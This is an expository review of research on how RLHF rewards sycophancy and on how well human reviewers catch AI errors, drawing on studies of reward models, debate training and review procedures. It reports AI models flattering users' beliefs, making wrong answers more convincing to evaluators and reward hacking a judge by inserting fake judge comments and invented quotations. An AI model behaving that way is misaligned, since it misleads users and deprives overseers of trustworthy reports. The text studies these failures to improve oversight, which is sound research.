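Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns approval into training in three steps. First, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r that predicts those choices:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this last step, in which

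new odds of answer 1 over answer 2 = old odds × e^(β(r₁ − r₂))

and β is the strength of the optimisation.

Suppose engineers rate reports on stopped trucks, and the fault is always in module A or module B. A report earns one point for being right, because the engineers catch some errors, and two points for naming the module they suspected in the ticket, because they like reports that fit their suspicions. If they wrongly suspected A, a report that names A scores 2 and a correct report that names B scores 1. By the first formula, the engineers prefer the wrong report 73% of the time.

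Now suppose that the suspected module is the right one in 80% of tickets, and that before training the model is right 90% of the time, regardless of which module is suspected. The second formula gives these results.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Right | Wrong, agrees with the ticket | Wrong, contradicts the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 90.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
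| 2 | 91.0% | 9.0% | less than 0.1% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 13.8% | less than 0.1% |

Light training makes the model more accurate, partly because agreeing with the ticket is usually right. By β = 2 most of that gain is gone, though a developer who tracked only accuracy would still see a small improvement over the model before training. Almost all of the model's errors now repeat the engineer's own mistake, and there are more than four times as many of these errors as before training.

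The model can match its explanation to each engineer's suspicion because the ticket includes it, just as the employee in the yes-men model knows his boss's estimate. Without the engineer's guess, a model can still learn beliefs that most raters share, such as that sudden stops usually come from module A. Hiding the guess would therefore prevent the model from matching individual suspicions, but not shared beliefs.

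Shapira and colleagues show that weak optimisation increases sycophancy when answers that agree with a false belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Optimisation can only amplify agreeing answers that the model already gives, so it has little effect on a model that almost never gives them. In the truck example with β = 2, a model that was right 90% of the time before training ends up right on 55% of the misleading tickets, while one that was right 99% of the time ends up right on 93%.

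Developers can produce the same effect without training, by generating several answers and showing the one the reward model scores highest. With ten drafts from the original truck model, the chance that at least one repeats the ticket's wrong guess is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the reward model would score such a draft highest.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the language model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training. A larger penalty could teach a model to contradict people who are right.

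### Evidence that raters reward agreement

In the best-known study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four writing tasks. In the kind of human preference data that developers use for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

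These results support each step of the argument for the assistants of 2023. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update because of sycophancy also fits them. Shapira and colleagues cite company reports that such lapses came from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Developers can also use rewards to reduce sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which examines sycophancy in 106 language models, cites a description of a training reward designed for that purpose.

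Feedback from users is probably riskier than feedback from paid raters. Users judge answers to their own questions, so their beliefs can influence their ratings, while paid raters may have no opinion on the matter.

Most of this research measures what models write. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that it doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers. It can therefore show that a model agrees with a mistaken user without showing that the agreement made a reviewer more likely to approve the mistake.

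### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did measure approval. In one task, a model answered two-option questions about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

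| | Wrong answers approved: before → after | All evaluations that were mistaken: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness. With the general reward, about half of the story answers were right both before and after training, so one minus twice the evaluators' error rate roughly gives the gap between how often they accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. That gap fell from about 18 percentage points to about 4. The trained story model invented evidence that sounded better and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tended to try.

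Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with the training, which they describe in their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never received the stories, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The language model received only the beginning of each story, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Even before RLHF, it chose option B 88.5% of the time. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

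Training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they can't say whether people would still have approved more of the remaining errors.

Their criticism makes the original experiment poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It may also be a poor guide to scalable oversight, where the overseer often lacks the information needed to check an answer. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing and no longer fell as the reward rose. A grader who can't check answers may therefore teach a model nothing useful, yet not teach it to mislead either.

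Wen and colleagues didn't record what the evaluators believed before they saw the model's answer, so the results can't show that the model learned to confirm anyone's beliefs. They show that its arguments became more convincing in general.

### How much is there before any reward

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training to find where sycophancy originates. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example conversations. Preference optimisation, the only stage that trains directly on preferences, teaches it to produce answers that raters would choose.

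They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". From the probabilities the model assigned to the options, they calculated

lead = ln(probability of its own answer ÷ probability of the suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If it gives its original answer 80% probability and the suggested one 10%, its lead is ln 8, or about 2.1, and a push of 1 won't change its answer. The same push would change the answer of a model whose lead was 0.5. Counting changed answers therefore can't distinguish a model that the user's suggestion doesn't affect from one that started with a large lead.

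Every base model already moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further for a professor than for a stranger who is usually wrong. This probably came from imitation, since nobody had yet rewarded these models for pleasing anyone. Some of the movement wasn't deference, because merely writing "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Later training mostly kept the order in which models ranked their sources, but multiplied the lead of each model's preferred answer by between 2 and 20. The finished models therefore changed their answers less often in this test, even though they gave the user's opinion no less weight. The larger leads would also make wrong answers harder for a user to correct.

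The pattern was different in conversation. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, including many answers it had held firmly. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer by replying "I think the answer is X", the later versions switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. The same sentence had changed 12% to 52% of those answers when it came before the question.

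The habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, although it looks like an effect of reward. Preference optimisation then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Blank and colleagues, which found that the tendency to give way grows mainly during preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning could also pass on the effects of reward if the example conversations came from a chatbot trained on approval.

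Models don't always give way to the reviewer. The finished Qwen2.5 model changed only about a quarter of the answers it had held most firmly, fewer than its base model did.

The conversation tests used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and the models answered with a single letter without reasoning first. Evidence about larger systems working on realistic tasks is more scattered. One example is the agent that followed a misleading ticket in the truck study. Yao and colleagues also measured only the models' answers. A model that switches to the user's answer can usually write reasons for it, but these results don't show whether it picks the reasons the user would find most familiar.

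### Choosing the side that the judge favours

Models can also adapt when they have only a description of the reviewer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions and asked four models for their views several times in different words. They kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. For each, they wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. A model that put duty above retribution, for instance, faced a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes. The model then chose which side to defend.

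All four models abandoned their earlier view much more often when they had read about the judge than when they hadn't. Expecting an opponent made no consistent difference. The two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often before a consultancy.

The models were instructed to convince the judge and win the game, so choosing the side the judge already favoured was a sensible strategy. The experiment shows that models can work out what a described reviewer is likely to think and use it, but not that they would do so when simply asked for their best answer. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment also can't show whether a model would defend something false to please a judge.

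The judge's persona appeared only in the debaters' instructions. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and never took on that persona, so the experiment couldn't test whether adapting to it helped a model win. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges were similarly accurate whether or not the debaters knew the judges' profiles, which hints that such knowledge may not matter much when debaters have no special training.

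Carro and colleagues also report that models won more often when they defended their own earlier view, and take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. But the winning sides may have benefited more from the judge's prior beliefs than from better arguments. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whichever debater argued for it, with 78% to 86% agreement across repeated judgements. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, as similarly trained models might, then a model defending its own view was usually defending the judge's view too. When another AI judge compared individual arguments, it rated the arguments models made against their own views as clearer and more relevant.

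### Training against a judge

Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts are rewarded for persuading the judge, but each also faces an opponent who gains by exposing its tricks. An early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that this setup helped. As the debaters improved, they used more evidence from the text under discussion, and they were more likely to learn helpful habits than models trained to argue alone as consultants.

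*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and RLAIF is training on an AI judge's feedback instead of a person's. The researchers trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining share as its reward.

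Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, much as in the truck example. The solver learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

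The critic also learned tricks. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, it invented quotations from the solver's work. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because only objections earned a reward. In a separate test, solvers instructed to give wrong answers also learned to ignore that instruction and solved the problems. Reward can thus override the designer's instructions, with good or bad results.

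The same paper describes a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues with a less favourable result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge grew worse during training. The Google DeepMind researchers point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems, so Wells's team had restricted how long it could reason. This may explain part of the difference, but the two experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

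These experiments give clear evidence that models learn from reward to exploit a judge. However, the tricks the researchers describe, such as impersonation, length and false quotations, would work whatever the judge believed about the answer. They are probably also easier to learn than belief-matching, because they work on every question, while a judge's beliefs vary between questions. The evidence that models learn from reward to match beliefs mostly concerns users who state their view. None of these studies shows a model learning to fit its reasons to beliefs that a reviewer hasn't stated.

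The mathematics experiment could be extended to look for this adaptation. The judge got about a third of the problems wrong when the researchers had it solve them. When a solver reaches the same wrong answer, its explanation confirms the judge's mistake. The researchers could check whether the solver's errors match the judge's more often late in training than early. The overlap could also grow without adaptation, because related models make many of the same mistakes and the easier errors may disappear first. The model trained on correct answers would therefore be a useful comparison, since the judge played no part in its training.

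## Errors that no reviewer expects

Training on a reviewer's approval removes the errors she catches and leaves those she misses. Some match her own beliefs, and others are mistakes she has never thought of and so never checks for. These unexpected mistakes matter especially for scalable oversight, because an AI more capable than its overseer may go wrong in ways no person has.

The engineer who reviews the AI's diagnoses of stopped trucks could approve a wrong one for three reasons. She may share the error, as when she and the AI both wrongly blame module A. She may overlook an error she would recognise if somebody pointed it out, such as a log entry from the wrong day. Or the true cause may be something she has never considered, such as the clocks of two modules drifting apart, and she wouldn't see what was wrong even if somebody showed her the relevant log entries. A colleague who once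 spent a week on a clock fault might only overlook that error, so whether an error is shared, overlooked or unconsidered depends on the reviewer too.

Bayes' rule shows why unconsidered errors are so hard to catch. The engineer gives module A 80% and module B 20%, which leaves nothing for any other cause, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose the logs show messages arriving out of order, which happens in 90% of clock faults, 10% of faults in module A and 2% of faults in module B. Then

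P(fault in A | logs) = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.02) ≈ 0.95

Evidence of a clock fault has made her surer that module A is the cause. If she had initially given the clocks a 5% probability and reduced the other two probabilities in proportion, she would now give module A 61% and the clocks 36%, enough to justify checking them. Reserving some probability for "something else" would help less, because she can't say how likely the logs would be under a cause she can't name.

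### Looking where past errors were

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who oversee AI agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. Past failures are an obvious guide to what to spot-check.

People's memories may be a poor record of such errors. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted failures that users had described on Reddit into 23 types, then asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to recall a failure of their own. Only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 types, compared with about 18 if the answers had been spread evenly at random. How often people recalled a type of failure was also unrelated to how many had experienced it. Nobody recalled an agent being too positive towards the user, for example, but 13 of the 16 participants who later read a description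 of this failure said it had happened to them. In 64 of 365 ratings, participants called a failure implausible, although every type had happened to at least one person in the study.

Participants also expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people also only know about the failures they noticed. The Reddit posts have the same gap, because nobody can report a failure that no user noticed.

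In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed how 36 participants checked short Python functions they had used a coding agent to write. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests didn't catch, and participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. One program was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

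Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What the participant did | Defects not fixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
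| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Most of these look like overlooked errors. When participants produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it 30 times out of 35. Participants who didn't produce that evidence might have done worse with it, since people who think of the right test probably understand the problem better. The five times participants had the evidence and didn't recognise it are closer to the unconsidered case.

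Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen which of their earlier solutions were wrong. Seeing their mistakes may have taught them to look harder, or they may have improved with practice. The effect of failed tests is less certain. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggest that failure makes people alert for a short time. However, the 11 cases come from only six people, and 50% is not clearly higher than the 39% for defects that came before the failed tests.

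### Flaws that an explanation leaves out

A good explanation might draw attention to a flaw that nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with image classifiers that they had deliberately trained to rely on misleading signals. For example, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age relied on the tag. In other models the signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it predict the associated class more than 85% of the time.

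One kind of explanation in the study scores how much a model relies on concepts the user chooses. For hand X-rays, these were parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect. The scores for these concepts didn't reveal whether a model was relying on the tag. The tag showed up only when somebody thought to test for it, and the blur was hard to detect even then. An explanation built from the reviewer's own concepts can therefore look normal when the model is relying on something else.

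Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some participants knew that the models might rely on misleading signals. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: flawed model | Warned: sound model | Warned: flawed model |
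|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that all the explanations were ineffective without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the flawed models. Even with a warning, only those who saw concept scores did. But "ineffective" is a little strong, because without a warning, people who saw important pixels or concept scores rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated them the same. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may help find unknown signals of this kind.

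An explanation can also distract people from something odd that is plainly visible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated flat prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the formula's prediction, but only some saw the formula itself, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. One flat had three bathrooms and only one bedroom, so the predicted price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

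The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before seeing the formula. It returned in the fourth, but largely vanished among people warned that the flat was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula's details had distracted people from the flat itself. If so, people overlooked an error they could have recognized, since three bathrooms are clearly a lot for one bedroom. Participants may also have found it natural that bathrooms add value, but the experiments didn't vary how familiar the formula's reasoning was.

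These early results come from simple models, but newer studies of language models and agents also suggest that people miss what an explanation leaves out. In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral arguments, participants reported an error in 69% of arguments that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that skipped an important step, where there was no wrong sentence to notice. They also reported an error in 15.5% of sound arguments, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. AI models given the same task also did worst on omissions, so replacing human reviewers with AI ones may not solve the problem.

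*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, the agent logged that it had added three items to a restaurant order, and the participant believed it although the basket in the browser held only two. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Of the three summary formats tested, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The samples are very small, but the difficulty makes sense, because a list of what an agent did doesn't naturally include the sources it never opened.

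### Mistakes that people don't make

Some AI mistakes are so unlike human ones that they look absurd. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, compared advisers that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. They had 305 people answer 50 questions on one of three subjects: whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. They then created advice by changing some correct answers to wrong ones. A human-like adviser made its mistakes on the questions people most often got wrong, an unhuman one on those nearly everybody got right, and a third at random.

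Another 596 people answered the questions before and after seeing one adviser's answers. Their final answers matched the human-like adviser's 84% of the time and the unhuman one's 58% of the time. Most of this gap arose because their initial answers already matched 74% and 43% of the time. But when the advice contradicted their initial answers, they also followed the human-like adviser more often (43%, against 26%). They thought the human-like adviser was more accurate, although it wasn't.

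The next table covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. The rates come from the researchers' regression.

| Adviser's mistakes | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 46.7% | 33.7% | 13.0 points |
| Random | 36.6% | 21.0% | 15.6 points |
| Unhuman | 35.7% | 12.2% | 23.5 points |

In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' regression, people were significantly better at telling good advice from bad with the unhuman adviser than with the random one. This suggests that the type of mistake affects how well people judge advice, although the researchers see no evidence of that here. People were also slightly more accurate overall after advice from the unhuman adviser than from the human-like one, partly because the unhuman adviser was right on the questions that people usually got wrong.

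The unhuman mistakes were easy to reject because most people could answer those questions themselves. A reviewer who can't answer a question couldn't spot a strange mistake this way. The human-like adviser often made the same mistakes as the participants, and those mistakes never appear in the table because the advice agreed with the participant.

### Refusing what is true but surprising

Participants refused the unhuman adviser's correction 64% of the time when the adviser was right and they were wrong. The clinicians in the melanoma study and the participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues also rejected many correct answers. People in the pricing experiments would have done better on ordinary flats if they had copied the formula's prediction instead of adjusting it. Rosbach and colleagues warn that clinicians who disregard accurate but conflicting outputs may lose much of the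 benefit of AI. The intensive-care doctors who found an AI's reasons physiologically implausible ran the same risk.

Rejecting a correct but surprising diagnosis is a harder mistake to notice than approving a wrong one. If the engineer approves a wrong diagnosis, the truck stops again, but if she rejects a correct one, she may never learn that it was right.

Suppose the AI makes 100 surprising claims about the trucks, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong. The engineer's ordinary check passes 90% of right claims and 40% of wrong ones. For surprising claims, she could use a stricter check that passes 50% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. The table also shows the results for a better AI, whose surprising claims are right 80 times out of 100.

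| | Right claims approved | Wrong claims approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 right, ordinary check | 36 | 24 | 72 |
| 40 right, stricter check | 20 | 6 | 74 |
| 80 right, ordinary check | 72 | 8 | 84 |
| 80 right, stricter check | 40 | 2 | 58 |

With the first AI, the stricter check catches 18 more errors and loses 16 discoveries, so it is worthwhile if approving an error does at least as much harm as rejecting a discovery. With the better AI, it catches six more errors and loses 32 discoveries, so it is worthwhile only if approving an error does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a discovery.

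The engineer should therefore decide how strict to be based on how often the AI's surprising claims are right, which may differ from how likely they seem to her. She can learn how often they are right only by testing some she would otherwise have rejected. If a machine can check the claim itself, as with some mathematical proofs, she has no reason to reject it for being strange.

### Strange errors with familiar explanations

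The stricter check also depends on wrong claims looking surprising. Suppose 30 of the first AI's 60 wrong claims come with explanations in terms the engineer knows well, so she gives them only the ordinary check. She then approves 12 of those and three of the other 30, which makes 15 errors instead of six, and she still rejects half of the correct discoveries.

A model could easily make a strange error while its explanation looked familiar. The bone-age model could rely on a hospital tag while its explanation described the bones. Its answers would look ordinary as long as the tag correlated with the child's age. Some explanations in the bail experiment hid the use of race and gender in the same way.

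People may therefore notice errors a human wouldn't make more easily in an answer than behind a familiar explanation. The experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues is fairly good evidence that ordinary people notice such errors in answers, at least on questions they find easy. The idea that a familiar explanation hides these errors is mostly an inference. The X-ray models show how this could happen, and the studies of moral arguments and browser agents show that people miss omissions and accept processes that look reasonable. None of these studies compared strange errors with ordinary ones behind the same kind of explanation.

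Repeating the experiment with reasons attached to the advice would test the idea directly. For example, the unhuman adviser might say that an obviously middle-aged man is under 21 and cite his smooth skin, the sort of reason people often give when guessing someone's age. Without reasons, participants followed only 12% of this adviser's wrong advice when it contradicted them, compared with 34% for the human-like adviser. If familiar reasons raised the first figure by more than the second, they would be making strange errors in particular harder to notice, as well as making advice more persuasive in general.

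## Changes to the review procedure that have been tested

Researchers have tried several ways of getting people to review AI output more carefully. A change that only makes people more suspicious may lead them to accept less of the output without making them better at telling correct output from incorrect output. Most of the trials provide little evidence about cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, so they are more useful for understanding automation bias than explanations that confirm what the reviewer already believes.

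### Recording one's own judgement first

If the engineer writes down her own diagnosis before she opens the AI's report, the report can't shape her first impression. But she may then cling to what she wrote, as Rosenbacke observed in physicians.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) had trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and choose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for each. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards, while another saw the advice together with the scenario. Half of the advice each person saw was misleading. For example, one scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. In the misleading version of its advice, the AI inferred that the student wasn't engaged and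 recommended calling on students at random.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the same two procedures among 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. A red triangle marked the findings that an AI classified as present. In the table, a teacher counts as having accepted advice if they chose both its plan and its reason. The radiologists' figures cover the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

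| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers, advice first | 66% | 47% | 19 points |
| Trainee teachers, own judgement first | 65% | 26% | 39 points |
| Radiologists, advice first | 96% | 38% | 58 points |
| Radiologists, own judgement first | 94% | 34% | 60 points |

Judging first doubled the trainee teachers' discrimination. It may also have reduced their acceptance of right advice, since the data are compatible with a loss of about 12 points. Among the radiologists, it slightly lowered acceptance of both right and wrong advice and left discrimination about the same. Only eight of them judged first, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

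Those eight revised only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's, although the AI was more accurate overall (94%, against 90% for their final diagnoses). Writing down an answer first can't explain most of this resistance, because the radiologists who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw its flags from the start. The trainee teachers were more flexible, and corrected more than a third of their wrong first answers when the advice was right.

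In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people gave up their first judgements too easily. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, but only 43% still had the right answer afterwards. This was not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment first. An organisation could still use first judgements by recording them and sending a colleague every case in which the reviewer changed her mind.

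That would not catch cases where the reviewer starts out wrong and the AI agrees. The radiologists revised 70 diagnoses, but only five were among the more than 9,000 on which they and the AI had agreed. Most of those 9,000 were probably right, so few needed changing, but nothing in the procedure prompted the radiologists to check them again. Judging first at least ensures that the AI didn't cause the reviewer's mistake.

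### Forcing people to think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tasted similar. An AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The researchers called these three methods cognitive forcing and found no significant differences between them.

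When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion from the start agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing groups. Acceptance of right suggestions differed less, at about 72% and 67%, as estimated from the published averages. The gap between accepting right and wrong suggestions was therefore about 19 percentage points in the forcing groups, compared with 8 for people who saw the suggestion from the start. Overall accuracy hardly changed (56% and 57%), because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so a small loss on right suggestions cancelled most of the gain on wrong ones.

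Forcing didn't make up for the harm done by wrong suggestions. On the questions the AI got wrong, people in the forcing groups answered 27% correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Participants also tended to do best on these questions with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation might find it hard to keep using such a method.

Buçinca and colleagues expected that people who had to wait would form a guess and then check whether the explanation supported it. That should help if the guess is right, but in a case of false confirmation the extra thought may only make the person more confident. The published results don't separate these cases.

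### Considering the opposite

A more specific instruction might prevent this bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the experiment on capital punishment with new instructions. Asking students to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little. Other students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and this largely removed the bias.

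Neither of the invented studies was correct, so the experiment measured whether people were even-handed, not whether they could tell a correct study from an incorrect one. The engineer could adapt the question by asking whether the same log entries would have convinced her if the report had used them to blame module B. This addresses confirming explanations more directly than judging first or waiting, because it changes how she reads an argument she already likes.

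In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had the AI give reasons for or against its answers depending on how much people trusted it. Participants answered a question, saw the AI's answer, answered again, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI out of 10. If the rating was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its next answer might be wrong, and if it was below 5, the AI gave reasons in favour of its next answer.

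In one experiment, a real language model helped people with science questions. The table covers only cases where trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Ordinary advice | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: switched to a wrong answer | 56% | 42% |
| Low trust: refused a right answer | 65% | 44% |
| Discrimination, low and high trust together | 17 points | 32 points |

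Adapting the explanations to people's level of trust helped them tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and it did the same in experiments with doctors. Always showing the opposing reasons worked less well, and when the AI was overconfident, it left people with high trust worse off than ordinary advice did. A ten-second pause before the final answer also helped when trust was high, but a message saying the AI was thinking didn't help when trust was low.

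The method depends on knowing how much a person trusts the AI at that moment, and the researchers inferred this poorly from earlier interactions. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real overseers often can't do. Srinivasan and Thomason left out the cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because people almost always keep their answer then, but those cases include every false confirmation. Since people with high trust saw the opposing reasons in those cases too, the existing data could show whether the reasons ever led anyone to reconsider a mistake they shared with the AI.

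A second opinion can also bring an alternative to mind. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that second opinions reduced reliance on wrong advice, except when they were presented as coming from another AI and mostly agreed with the first. That result alone doesn't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Warning people about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested a simpler remedy. Participants sorted tissue images for an invented disease by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each image and was always wrong about one mix of colours.

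In the first experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. They followed its wrong advice 13% of the time, compared with 29% for students who read nothing about its accuracy. Students who read that 80% of its recommendations were right followed its wrong advice 20% of the time. The groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so the warning about errors raised discrimination from about 70 to 85 points.

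In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced the rate, from about 30% to 17%. When the researchers repeated this with new participants, the rate was 35% without the warning and 32% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. People who did the task without AI misjudged only 4% of the same images.

The task was therefore easy for anyone who looked carefully, so a warning only had to make people do that. But the engineer may already have looked at the logs and found what she expected. She wouldn't learn from a warning about the AI's errors that her own belief could be wrong.

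The third experiment also showed that people can keep believing an AI's errors after they stop using it. Once the researchers had switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still misjudged 24% of the images it had got wrong. People who had received the warning misjudged 15% of them, and people who had never had the AI's help misjudged 6%.

### Making answers cheap to check

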